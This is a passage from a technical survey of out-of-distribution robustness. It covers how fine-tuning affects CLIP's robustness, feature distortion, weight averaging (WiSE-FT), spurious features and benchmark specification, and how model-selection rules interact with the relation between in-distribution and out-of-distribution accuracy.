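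Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, provide further evidence that effective robustness doesn't require training on captions. They took BiT, the image network pretrained on 300 million Google images, and matched its original classes to ImageNet's so that they could test it without training it on ImageNet. Its effective robustness was about the same as zero-shot CLIP's, and its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower.

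CLIP might also do well because its training data contains images like those in the OOD tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that were more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training images are, and accuracy hardly fell. But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that CLIP models trained only on natural images had much less effective robustness than usual on renditions, such as drawings, and about the usual amount on natural images. Both results can hold if CLIP needs to train on drawings, but not on ones that closely resemble the test images.

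Part of CLIP's lead also comes from using ImageNet as the only ID test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* shows that the comparison reverses when YFCC images serve as the ID test, since ImageNet models then lie above the line for YFCC models. It proposes predicting OOD accuracy from both ID tests at once:

logit(OOD accuracy) = *w*₁ logit(ID accuracy 1) + *w*₂ logit(ID accuracy 2) + *b*

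On CIFAR-10.2, this reduced the average effective robustness of ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6. The lead of CLIP-like models on ImageNet's shifted test sets shrank too. But the choice of ID test doesn't affect the drops in the table above, because each is a difference between accuracies on the same OOD images.

### Lower OOD accuracy, or a smaller gain than expected

On ImageNet-R, fine-tuning lowers CLIP's accuracy outright. On ImageNet-V2, accuracy rises, but by less than the usual trend predicts. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted to ordinary ImageNet models makes the second kind of loss measurable:

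logit(ImageNet-V2 accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

Applied to the CLIP figures of Wortsman and colleagues, it gives:

| Use of CLIP | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2, predicted (%) | ImageNet-V2, actual (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 64.7 | 70.5 | +5.8 |
| Linear probing | 85.2 | 75.5 | 75.8 | +0.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 76.9 | 76.8 | −0.1 |

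The fine-tuned model is 6.3 points more accurate on ImageNet-V2 than the zero-shot model, but it has lost all its effective robustness. A developer should still fine-tune if the new data resemble ImageNet-V2, but has a reason not to if they resemble ImageNet-R.

Andreassen and colleagues tracked this loss of robustness during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BiT on ImageNet and six smaller ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, testing each model after every epoch. Effective robustness rose and then fell, while ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising. By the end, no effective robustness remained on ImageNet-V2 or CIFAR-10.1, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from scratch had no significant effective robustness at any point in training.

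The peak in effective robustness is partly an artifact of how it is measured. On CIFAR-10.1, a model that lost no accuracy in the shift would have an effective robustness of 11.6 points at 50% ID accuracy, 14.2 at 70% and 3.9 at 98%. Andreassen and colleagues therefore also divided each model's effective robustness by this maximum. This removed the peak and left a mostly gradual decline. Fine-tuning still reduces effective robustness, but the early rise is weak evidence about what the networks learn.

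At their peak, these networks also made unusual predictions. The best BiT model correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet test images that every ordinary model got wrong (4.8% of the test set). Andreassen and colleagues looked through the 237 images it got right and found no pattern.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

Full fine-tuning cost CLIP more OOD accuracy than linear probing did. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two methods on ten shifts, along with a combination that trains the last layer first and then the whole network. The table gives ID / OOD accuracy in percent. The average also includes four shifted versions of ImageNet:

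| Training data → OOD data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Linear probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 / 92.3 | 91.8 / 82.7 | 97.5 / 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL, a similar set of photos | 97.3 / 82.4 | 91.8 / 85.1 | 97.5 / 90.7 |
| Living-17: some kinds of an animal → others | 97.1 / 77.8 | 96.5 / 82.2 | 97.8 / 82.6 |
| Entity-30: the same for broader categories | 93.6 / 60.7 | 90.6 / 63.2 | 93.7 / 62.3 |
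| DomainNet: sketches → photos, clip art, paintings | 84.5 / 55.5 | 89.4 / 79.7 | 91.6 / 80.7 |
| Satellite images: North America → Africa, Europe | 56.5 / 32.0 | 49.1 / 36.6 | 51.8 / 36.8 |
| Average | 85.1 / 59.3 | 82.9 / 66.2 | 85.7 / 68.9 |

Linear probing had higher OOD accuracy than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, all except the re-collected test sets CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2. Its average OOD lead was 6.9 points, which falls to 5.0 without DomainNet. DomainNet doesn't show a trade-off between in-distribution and OOD accuracy, because full fine-tuning did worse there both in and out of distribution.

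Kumar and colleagues explain the difference with linear networks. Suppose the correct output is *y* = 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂. A network computes one feature, *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂, and its last layer multiplies this feature by *v*. Pretraining has set *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, so setting *v* = 2 gives the correct output. However, *x*₂ is 0 in every training example and varies in the OOD data.

Write *e* for the error *vb*₁*x*₁ − *y* on a training example. The gradients of the squared error are:

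- for *v*: 2*e* *b*₁*x*₁
- for *b*₁: 2*e* *v* *x*₁
- for *b*₂: 2*e* *v* *x*₂, which is always 0

Linear probing changes only *v*, which reaches 2. Full fine-tuning usually starts with a new last layer, here with *v* = 0, and changes *v* and *b*₁ together. It stops when *vb*₁ = 2, because the error on the training examples is then zero. With very small steps, *v*² and *b*₁² grow by equal amounts, so *v*² − *b*₁² stays at its initial value of −1. The only solution with positive values is *v* = 1.25 and *b*₁ = 1.60:

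| Method | *v* | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | Final weight on *x*₁ | Final weight on *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The fine-tuned network fits all the training data but gives *x*₂ too little weight, because its last layer matches the enlarged *b*₁ while *b*₂ hasn't changed. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Stopping early wouldn't help, since the weight on *x*₂ rises throughout training, from 0 to 1.25.

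Training the last layer first (linear probing) prevents the distortion. Once *v* is 2, the error is zero, so the gradients are zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. With real features, some error remains after linear probing, but it is smaller, so the features move less during fine-tuning.

This works only if the pretrained features are good. If pretraining had found *b*₂ = 2 instead of 1, linear probing would give *x*₂ a weight of 4, while full fine-tuning would give it 2.5, which is closer to the correct 2. The example also leaves out fine-tuning's advantage on ID data. When no last layer can fit the training data using imperfect features, fine-tuning can adjust those features, whereas linear probing keeps them fixed.

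Kumar and colleagues prove that when a linear network has good pretrained features but the training data don't cover every direction in the input space, its OOD error stays above a positive bound throughout fine-tuning.

### How well the explanation fits real networks

Experiments by Kumar and colleagues matched several of the theory's predictions. Even when they used the OOD test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% OOD, against 67.1% for linear probing. With a worse pretrained network on Living-17, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing both in distribution (96% against 92%) and OOD (71% against 66%).

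They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of Living-17 images. The average distance was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. When the last layer was trained first, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009. This is strong evidence that training the last layer first keeps the features close to where they began. The evidence for distortion itself is weaker, because the features of OOD images moved almost as far as those of ID images, whereas in the linear example the *x*₂ direction doesn't move at all.

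Kumar and colleagues and Wortsman and colleagues both fine-tuned CLIP's smaller ViT-B/16 model on ImageNet, but Wortsman and colleagues started with a last layer built from captions, which is already good before fine-tuning. Their ID accuracy was nearly equal to that of Kumar and colleagues (81.3% and 81.7%), but their accuracy on ImageNet-R was much higher (65.6% and 52.4%). The theory predicts this difference, although other training settings also differed. Wortsman and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could shift OOD accuracy by up to 8 points while ImageNet accuracy changed by 0.3 points.

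But feature distortion can't fully explain the loss of robustness. The zero-shot ViT-B/16 scored 77.6% on ImageNet-R, and linear probing lowered this to 70.8% without changing any features. Andreassen and colleagues found that effective robustness fell about as much when they trained only the last layer. Fitting only the last layer to ImageNet can evidently reduce robustness, perhaps because that layer relies on features that are useful only on ImageNet.

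### Averaging zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple remedy called WiSE-FT. It mixes the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, as Juneja and colleagues did with pairs of BERT models:

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ(zero-shot) + α θ(fine-tuned)

The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than either original. Trying another α requires no further training. These are the accuracies in percent for ViT-B/16, with the OOD average taken over the same five test sets as before:

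| α | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.6 | 58.1 |
| 0.2 | 76.4 | 68.7 | 80.1 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 80.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.7 | 82.6 | 73.2 | 75.2 | 60.6 |
| 0.9 | 82.1 | 72.0 | 69.5 | 56.6 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3 | 70.9 | 65.6 | 53.8 |

ID accuracy and average OOD accuracy both rise until α reaches 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.7, ID accuracy keeps rising while OOD accuracy falls, and above 0.7 both fall. A developer who chose α by ID accuracy would pick about 0.7 and lose 2.9 points of OOD accuracy compared with 0.4, but would still do much better than with ordinary fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data. For the larger ViT-L/14, an α of 0.5 gave 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 76.9% average OOD accuracy, compared with 86.2%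 and 68.6% for the fine-tuned model.

It is fairly clear why averaging works for linear probing, where averaging two last layers is the same as averaging their outputs. The zero-shot classifier is more confident on shifted images and the trained one is more confident on ImageNet, so the average tends to follow whichever is more accurate. Its success with whole networks is more surprising, because averaging two networks trained from different random weights usually gives one that is no better than guessing. Averaging also hurt performance for some pairs of BERT models, even though they shared their pretrained weights. Wortsman and colleagues found no such drop between zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP, but they don't have a full explanation.

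The method doesn't depend on CLIP's training with captions. On an image network pretrained on a Google dataset of 300 million images, an α of 0.8 raised OOD accuracy by 2.2 points over fine-tuning and kept ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same averaging to early and late versions of a language model saved during fine-tuning, but to keep its answers varied rather than to raise OOD accuracy.

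### When fine-tuning raises OOD accuracy

Zero-shot models are a poor starting point for some tasks, and fine-tuning them then helps on both kinds of data. Wortsman and colleagues report these OOD scores in percent:

| OOD test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| FMoW-WILDS, worst region | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
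| YTBB-Robust, video frames (last layer only) | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 |

On the satellite images, zero-shot CLIP also had an ID accuracy of only 28.0%, so there was little accuracy to lose. Fine-tuning raised scores at new camera-trap sites too. The largest loss was 29 points, on the video frames, from training only a last layer.

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues found no trade-off on DomainNet. They trained a vision transformer on one style of image at a time, using seven methods from linear probing to full fine-tuning, and tested it on the other styles throughout training. OOD accuracy closely followed ID accuracy. This seems to contradict the large DomainNet loss that Kumar and colleagues found, but that study used only about 20,000 training images, all sketches, and another type of network with different pretraining.

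Li and colleagues did find a trade-off with adversarial examples. On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects, accuracy on ordinary test images reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy on adversarial images peaked at about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Adversarial robustness and accuracy on a new style of image can therefore change differently during fine-tuning.

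Other recent work still finds that unrestricted fine-tuning hurts performance outside the training data. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tries to prevent this by preserving the distances between CLIP's features during training. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to find matching images in specialized collections. Unrestricted training gave the best scores on the training collection but greatly lowered scores elsewhere. Penalizing the distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones did little to prevent this drop.

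### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

For language models, the debate is mostly about the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, while reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers and makes those with high rewards more likely. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) cites two studies that compared these methods. Chu and colleagues used a card game with arithmetic and a navigation task, and concluded that supervised fine-tuning tends to memorise its training data while reinforcement learning generalises better. The other study used medical multiple-choice questions, and out-of-distribution accuracy was 8 points higher with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning.

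Robot control shows a similar difference. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes results from RL4VLA, which trains a model to turn images and instructions into robot actions. Supervised fine-tuning succeeded in about 78% of ID trials and 55% of OOD trials, while reinforcement learning succeeded in about 94% and 75%. Repeating the training gave similar results. Reinforcement learning did better on both tests, so choosing the method by ID success would also have selected the one with higher OOD success. But two methods are not enough to establish a trend line, so the higher OOD success need not mean greater effective robustness.

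Newer studies dispute that supervised fine-tuning inherently generalizes worse than reinforcement learning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that it can match or exceed reinforcement learning on OOD data when the training data are suitable. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons often used short training, answers of uneven quality, or small and early models. The objection seems fair, since changing the learning rate alone also changed CLIP's OOD accuracy considerably.

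Some of these studies also use "OOD" in another sense. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) uses it for general abilities from pretraining that the fine-tuning did not target. Losing such an ability is different from doing the same task worse on shifted data, and preventing one loss does not necessarily prevent the other. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet photos into the training kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network's effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 still faded.

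## What the cases share and where they differ

In the nine cases, ID accuracy is an unreliable guide to OOD accuracy for several different reasons, and the evidence for those reasons varies in strength:

| Case | What changes | Pattern | Best-supported cause | Confidence in the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | backgrounds stop matching the birds | worst-group accuracy falls over part of the range | the background predicts the label only in training | high |
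| Camelyon17 | hospital, stain and scanner | wide scatter, with small declines within single networks | many solutions fit the training hospitals, and some depend on the stain | high for the scatter, moderate for the declines |
| iWildCam | camera site | rising, but nearly vertical when photos are split at random | near-copies of training photos in the ID test | fairly high |
| Chest X-rays | hospital | rising overall, falling on a selected 77% of images | hospital-specific features, wrong labels or different labelling rules | low |
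| Census records and arXiv | place or year | loose for incomes, a trade-off for papers | different pay for the same recorded characteristics; different category frequencies | fairly high for incomes, moderate for papers |
| CIFAR-10 with noise | random noise in every pixel | loose | networks differ in how much they rely on fine detail | moderate |
| Mislabelled training data | nuisance or spurious features | falling when models fit the wrong labels | memorised labels put weight on nuisance features | high in linear models, low in deep networks |
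| BERT and HANS | sentence pairs in which word overlap misleads | vertical | several solutions have equal ID accuracy | high |
| CLIP | drawings and other kinds of image | fine-tuning raises ID accuracy and often lowers OOD accuracy | distorted features and reliance on patterns specific to ImageNet | moderate |

### Four causes

The background in Waterbirds and word overlap in HANS both predict the label in training but can become useless or misleading after the shift. The HANS plot is vertical, while Waterbirds can show a falling trend, because the plot's shape depends on how much ID accuracy the spurious feature adds. Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time before and after the shift, and the spurious feature is right 90.5% of the time before it and 5% after. A model that switches from the core feature to the spurious one gains half a point of ID accuracy and loses 85 points of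 OOD accuracy, which looks vertical on a plot.

When a shortcut raises ID accuracy a lot, ERM favours it, and a trade-off appears between ID and OOD accuracy. If the shortcut barely changes ID accuracy, several solutions score about the same on ID data, and the random seed can determine which one training finds.

Training data in which the shortcut fails can help. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that on Colored MNIST, standard methods did badly on a test domain with the colours reversed. The gap between the worst domain and the median one was still large after adding a training domain in which colour predicted the label in the usual way, but was much smaller after adding one with the colours reversed.

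Noisy images and mislabelled training data can do damage even without a spurious feature. The damage in both cases depends on how much weight a model puts on features that the shift disturbs, such as fine detail or nuisance features. *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, by Lynch, Kaddour and Silva, describes a dataset built without any spurious correlation they could think of between interpretable factors. Classifiers still did worse OOD than ID. This shows that removing obvious shortcuts isn't enough to prevent a loss of accuracy, though the result concerns the size of the loss rather than the trend across models.

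Measurement flaws can change the plot of OOD against ID accuracy even when the models stay the same. Near-duplicates in the ID test set did this on iWildCam, and the small number of slides may have added to the scatter on Camelyon17. An OOD test set can also resemble the training data more than it appears to, which is why *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* calls the apparent OOD generalization of models trained on web-scale data an illusion.

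These causes often occur together. Camelyon17, for example, has an underspecified task, a misleading stain, overlapping patches in the ID test set and only ten test slides, so no single experiment has separated all of their effects.

### When a test can reveal reliance on a spurious feature

A rising trend could mean that models don't rely on spurious features, or that relying on them doesn't lower OOD accuracy on the test. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the second explanation applies to many popular benchmarks. They call a split into ID and OOD data well specified if a model that uses only core features has higher OOD accuracy than one that uses every feature that helped in training. Otherwise, the split is misspecified for testing whether models avoid spurious features.

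The term "well-specified", which describes a benchmark, is easy to confuse with Teney and colleagues' "misspecified", which describes a training objective. The usual training objective is misspecified on a well-specified benchmark, because the best ID solution on such a benchmark is not the best OOD solution.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a workshop paper that preceded this work, describes in words how far the spurious feature must shift: the correlation must reverse, or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough. In the Waterbirds example, where shape was right 80% of the time, "far enough" meant that the background had to be right less than 80% of the time after the shift. However, the model in that example followed either the shape or the background on each image, while most classifiers combine the two.

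Suppose shape and background each give a score with a standard deviation of 1, and the two scores vary independently within each class. Write *k* for the average distance of the shape score from its midpoint, in the direction of the correct class. Write *s* for the same distance for the background before the shift, and *s′* for the distance after it. The best ID classifier weights the scores by *k* and *s*, so its OOD accuracy is

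Φ((*k*² + *ss′*) / √(*k*² + *s*²))

Shape alone has an accuracy of Φ(*k*). The split is therefore well specified if

*s′* < *k*(√(*k*² + *s*²) − *k*) / *s*

With 80% accuracy for shape and 95% for background in training, *k* is 0.84 and *s* is 1.64. The threshold for *s′* is 0.51, which means that the background must be right less than about 70% of the time. The OOD accuracies in percent are:

| Background right after the shift | Shape only | Background only | Both, with the best ID weights |
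|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 80 | 85 | 90.4 |
| 75 | 80 | 75 | 83.7 |
| 50 | 80 | 50 | 64.9 |
| 5 | 80 | 5 | 14.0 |

At 75%, the background is a worse guide than the shape, but combining them still beats using the shape alone. Whether a split is well specified depends on the kind of classifier as well as on the data. In this example, the 50% in the real Waterbirds test set is low enough for the split to be well specified for both kinds of classifier.

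Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues also prove that well-specified shifts with a perfect positive line have measure zero, meaning that a shift drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of having both properties. On a perfect positive line, a model with higher ID accuracy always has higher OOD accuracy. But under a well-specified shift, the model that uses all the features does better ID and worse OOD than the one that uses only core features.

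Real trends are never perfect, however, and a plot contains only the models that someone trained. Here are eight invented ones. Four use only shape, with different levels of skill, and four follow the background on a random fifth of the images. The background is right 95% of the time before the shift and 50% after it. The entries are ID / OOD accuracy in percent:

| Skill at recognising shape | Shape only | Background for a fifth of images |
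|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 / 60 | 67 / 58 |
| 70 | 70 / 70 | 75 / 66 |
| 80 | 80 / 80 | 83 / 74 |
| 90 | 90 / 90 | 91 / 82 |

In every row, using the background raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, so the split is well specified. But the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy across all eight models is 0.91, because the models differ much more in skill than in their use of the background. A strong positive correlation is therefore weaker evidence of misspecification than one might infer from the theorem.

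A split without a rising trend isn't necessarily well specified either. Leaked photos, too few test slides and random noise can all weaken a trend, even when the split doesn't test for a spurious feature.

### What the audit found

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the widely used datasets they examined have accuracy on the line. According to *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the datasets came from WILDS and DomainBed, a collection of image datasets for testing how well methods generalize to new sources. The team also applied its framework to CivilComments.

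The correlations that Salaudeen and colleagues later calculated for OODSelect fit this result, ranging from 0.80 to 0.99 on the seven full test sets. By contrast, *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) notes that validation and test accuracy are negatively correlated on Colored MNIST, because the link between colour and label flips in the test domain.

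An earlier clinical study, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), used the South as the new region in one test on eICU, a set of American intensive-care records. ERM did as well there as reference models trained on data from the South, so the region was probably not OOD. The study concluded that it would be unfair to judge robustness methods by this test. It also found that forcing a model to use the same features across sources could significantly lower accuracy when the new source wasn't really different.

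IRM can be more accurate than ERM when a correlation reverses in the test data, although it was less accurate at Camelyon17's fifth hospital. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* reports this result for a version of CivilComments arranged so that the link between toxicity and the mention of a demographic group reversed in the test data. A developer who saw only one of these tests could draw the wrong conclusion about IRM.

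Chest X-rays from the Covid-19 pandemic are another possible source of well-specified tests. ITN Online describes models whose accuracy fell by half on images meant to represent new hospitals, which the researchers took as strong evidence of confounding factors. But a large drop alone doesn't show whether out-of-distribution accuracy rises or falls as in-distribution accuracy rises.

The choice of score also affects what a test reveals. Koh and colleagues use average error for new hospitals and cameras, but the highest error of any demographic group for CivilComments. In Waterbirds, a large test set from the training source could reveal reliance on the background if models were scored on their worst group, because the small groups in which the background is misleading would be counted separately. But the groups have to match the shortcut. Dividing satellite images by region, for example,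 did not reveal a falling trend.

Stanford HAI reports that the team advises researchers to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This is sensible for comparing methods meant to resist spurious features, but such benchmarks can't show how often those features cause harm in practice, because researchers would have chosen them for lacking accuracy on the line.

### How common are broken trends?

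The best evidence that falling trends are rare comes from Wenzel and colleagues. They fine-tuned nine architectures on datasets from ten tasks, using either the full training set or only 10 or 100 examples per class. Some runs updated the whole network and others only the last layer. None of the 172 pairs of ID and OOD data showed a falling trend.

Wenzel and colleagues also compared ID accuracy with other measures, such as calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and accuracy on artificially corrupted images. Among the measures that need only one dataset, ID accuracy was the best single predictor of OOD accuracy. But when they looked for common factors behind all the scores, they found one that appeared only in the OOD scores, so ID performance cannot fully explain OOD performance. Higher calibration error went with higher OOD accuracy on Terra Incognita but with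 lower OOD accuracy on the satellite images.

None of the 172 pairs showed a falling trend, but they come from only 36 datasets, many of them used in several pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of falling trends would be 1.7%. Counting the ten tasks instead raises the limit to about 26%. Both figures also assume that the tasks are a random sample of real shifts and that a decline could have shown up in the models that were trained.

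That last assumption is doubtful. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and such pretraining removed the falling trend on CIFAR-10-Neg. Wenzel and colleagues also chose four combinations of learning rate and training time that included each architecture's best performers. This may have left few models in the region where a trade-off would show.

Teney and colleagues make a similar objection to other studies. They cite one benchmark whose creators tuned every model for ID accuracy, obtained 98–99% throughout and reported no correlation with OOD performance. With such a narrow range, the study had little chance of finding a correlation. Teney and colleagues also list inverse patterns that other researchers had published without much comment, including bell-shaped curves in work on reusing fine-tuned models. These examples show that OOD accuracy can fall as ID accuracy rises, but not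 how often it does, because the team specifically looked for such cases.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, by Mania and Sra, offers a reason to expect OOD accuracy to rise with ID accuracy. It assumes that two models agree more often than their accuracies alone would imply, and proves that a linear trend must follow unless the shift is large. For example, if only model B is right on 4% of ID images and only model A is right on another 1%, B leads by 3 points. If a shift only changes how common each image is, and B's 4% stays the same, A's 1% must grow more than fourfold for A to overtake B.

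Many benchmarks may not contain shifts of this kind. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that the team behind NICO++, a benchmark of 200,000 images, measured the shifts in earlier datasets and found only a narrow range.

OODSelect in effect searches for the images that only the weaker models get right. Its subsets are compatible with Mania and Sra's explanation, because selecting images this way is itself a large, targeted shift. They are also compatible with the rising trends that Wenzel and colleagues found on full test sets.

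Salaudeen and colleagues discuss a further objection, citing Wenzel and colleagues, that a correlation isn't spurious if it still helps on the whole OOD test set. They reply that a harmful association can be common in both the training and the test data. If most nurses in both are women, a model that uses gender to guess occupation may do well on average but misclassify male nurses. Part of this disagreement is about what "spurious" means. A feature can be reliable for one shift and spurious for another, so the term only makes sense for a particular shift or group.

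The sources disagree mainly about what to infer. Wenzel and colleagues advise developers to maximize ID accuracy to get high OOD accuracy, but that advice fails where OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the creators of OODSelect, as saying that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6–75% of new data. The correlations don't support a claim that strong, because a falling trend on a subset doesn't mean the top model is the worst there.

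The abstract of the OODSelect paper has two versions. In one, the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of OOD examples, while in the conference version it "can be" one. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since the PACS subset was tiny and two of the seven subsets had positive rank correlations.

### Does the size of the shift determine the pattern?

Teney and colleagues suggest ordering the patterns by the size of the shift, though they call this ordering "rather informal". Small shifts give a rising line. Larger ones make more features spurious, which leads first to scatter or a vertical line and then to a falling line. After an extreme shift, hardly anything a model learned is still useful.

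Some evidence supports it. Teney and colleagues point to experiments by Gokhale and colleagues that found an inverse pattern on three language-inference benchmarks, where the shifts were severe, and a positive one on question answering, where they were milder. The Waterbirds calculation also fits, since the slope changes from positive to increasingly negative as the background goes from being right 85% of the time to 50% and then 5%. But that calculation changes only one feature and keeps the models the same.

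The other cases contain several counterexamples:

- Isotropic and covariance-matched noise had similar overall strength on CIFAR-10, but the trend was loose with the first and tight with the second.
- Moving an income model from California to Puerto Rico cost about as much accuracy as moving one from younger to older Californians, but the trend was much looser for the first move.
- On the satellite images with an added spurious correlation, the trend went from rising to falling when half of the training labels were wrong, although the OOD test images were the same.
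- Colour augmentation tightened the trend on Camelyon17 without any change to the test hospital.

In the first two examples, the pattern depends on which features the shift affects and whether models differ in how much they rely on them. In the last two, the training changed while the OOD data stayed the same, so no measure of the test data alone could have predicted the pattern.

Teney and colleagues propose replacing the single scale with two: diversity shift, in which new kinds of input appear, and correlation shift, in which the relation between features and labels changes. These two scales would separate the two income examples better than the loss of accuracy does. They would still not separate the two kinds of noise, both of which leave the labels unchanged, or explain why different training can produce different trends on the same test data.

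## Choosing a model when in-distribution accuracy is not a guide

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training sources. They use the same rule to decide when to stop training, which architecture to use and how to set hyperparameters such as the learning rate. The rule works well when OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. But when the held-out data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, it favours models that exploit that correlation, as *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) points out.

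Teney and colleagues object that the rule also distorts research. If OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, keeping only the models with the best ID accuracy discards those with the best OOD accuracy. They cite a study in which Angarano and colleagues concluded that modern image architectures improve OOD accuracy more than special training methods do. Angarano and colleagues kept only the models with the best ID accuracy and trained each for a fixed, large number of epochs, although robustness often declines during fine-tuning. Researchers who select models this way can't find methods that raise OOD accuracy but lower ID accuracy, or test their assumption that the two rise together.

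Teney and colleagues recommend tracking several measures, such as accuracy on more than one distribution. This would reveal a trade-off, but a developer would still have to decide which measure matters most.

### Tuning on the test data

One alternative is to choose the model with the best accuracy on the OOD test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that this is not a valid way to compare methods meant for unseen sources. Anyone who tunes on the test source has used information about it, and with unlimited access could simply train on it. They compared three rules:

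- Training-source validation uses held-out data from all the training sources. It assumes that the new source resembles them.
- Leave-one-source-out validation holds out each training source in turn, averages the accuracies on the held-out sources, and retrains on all of them with the best settings. It assumes that the training and test sources come from the same population of sources.
- Test-source validation, or the "oracle", uses labelled data from the test source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 queries per method, one for each choice of hyperparameters, and no early stopping.

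These are the resulting OOD accuracies in percent:

| Selection rule | ERM, average of seven datasets | ERM, Terra Incognita | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sources | 67.0 | 47.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one source out | 63.8 | 46.2 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test source | 68.9 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Leave-one-source-out validation did worse than ordinary ID validation, mostly because of Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ERM averages 68.7% with leave-one-source-out validation and 69.5% with ID validation.

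On Colored MNIST, IRM has no advantage over ERM when models are selected on ID data, but leads by 11.7 points when they are selected on test data. This supports both sides, because selecting on ID data missed the better IRM models, as Teney and colleagues would predict, but finding them required labels that nobody has for a truly unseen source.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much researchers can gain by tuning on the test source. On DomainNet and NICO++, the gain over ID selection was between 0.07 and 1.26 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ERM by more than one point on average, so even a gain this small could decide a comparison between methods. The gain shrank by 35–79% when the same hyperparameters had to be used for three test sources at once.

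The objection applies to claims about unseen sources. If the maker of the fruit scale has labelled photos from the second shop, it should use them, because that shop's customers will use the scale.

### A separate OOD validation source

A common compromise is to choose the model using data from a third source, separate from the training and test sources. *OoD-Bench* (2021) states that this approach assumes that models that do well on the third source also do well on the test source.

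Koh and colleagues found that choosing a model on OOD validation data gave similar or slightly better OOD results than choosing on ID data. But a model that does well on one OOD source can do badly on another. On Camelyon17, CORAL and IRM did best at the fourth hospital and worst at the fifth. Using several validation sources reduces the risk that the choice depends on one unusual hospital.

### Agreement-on-the-line

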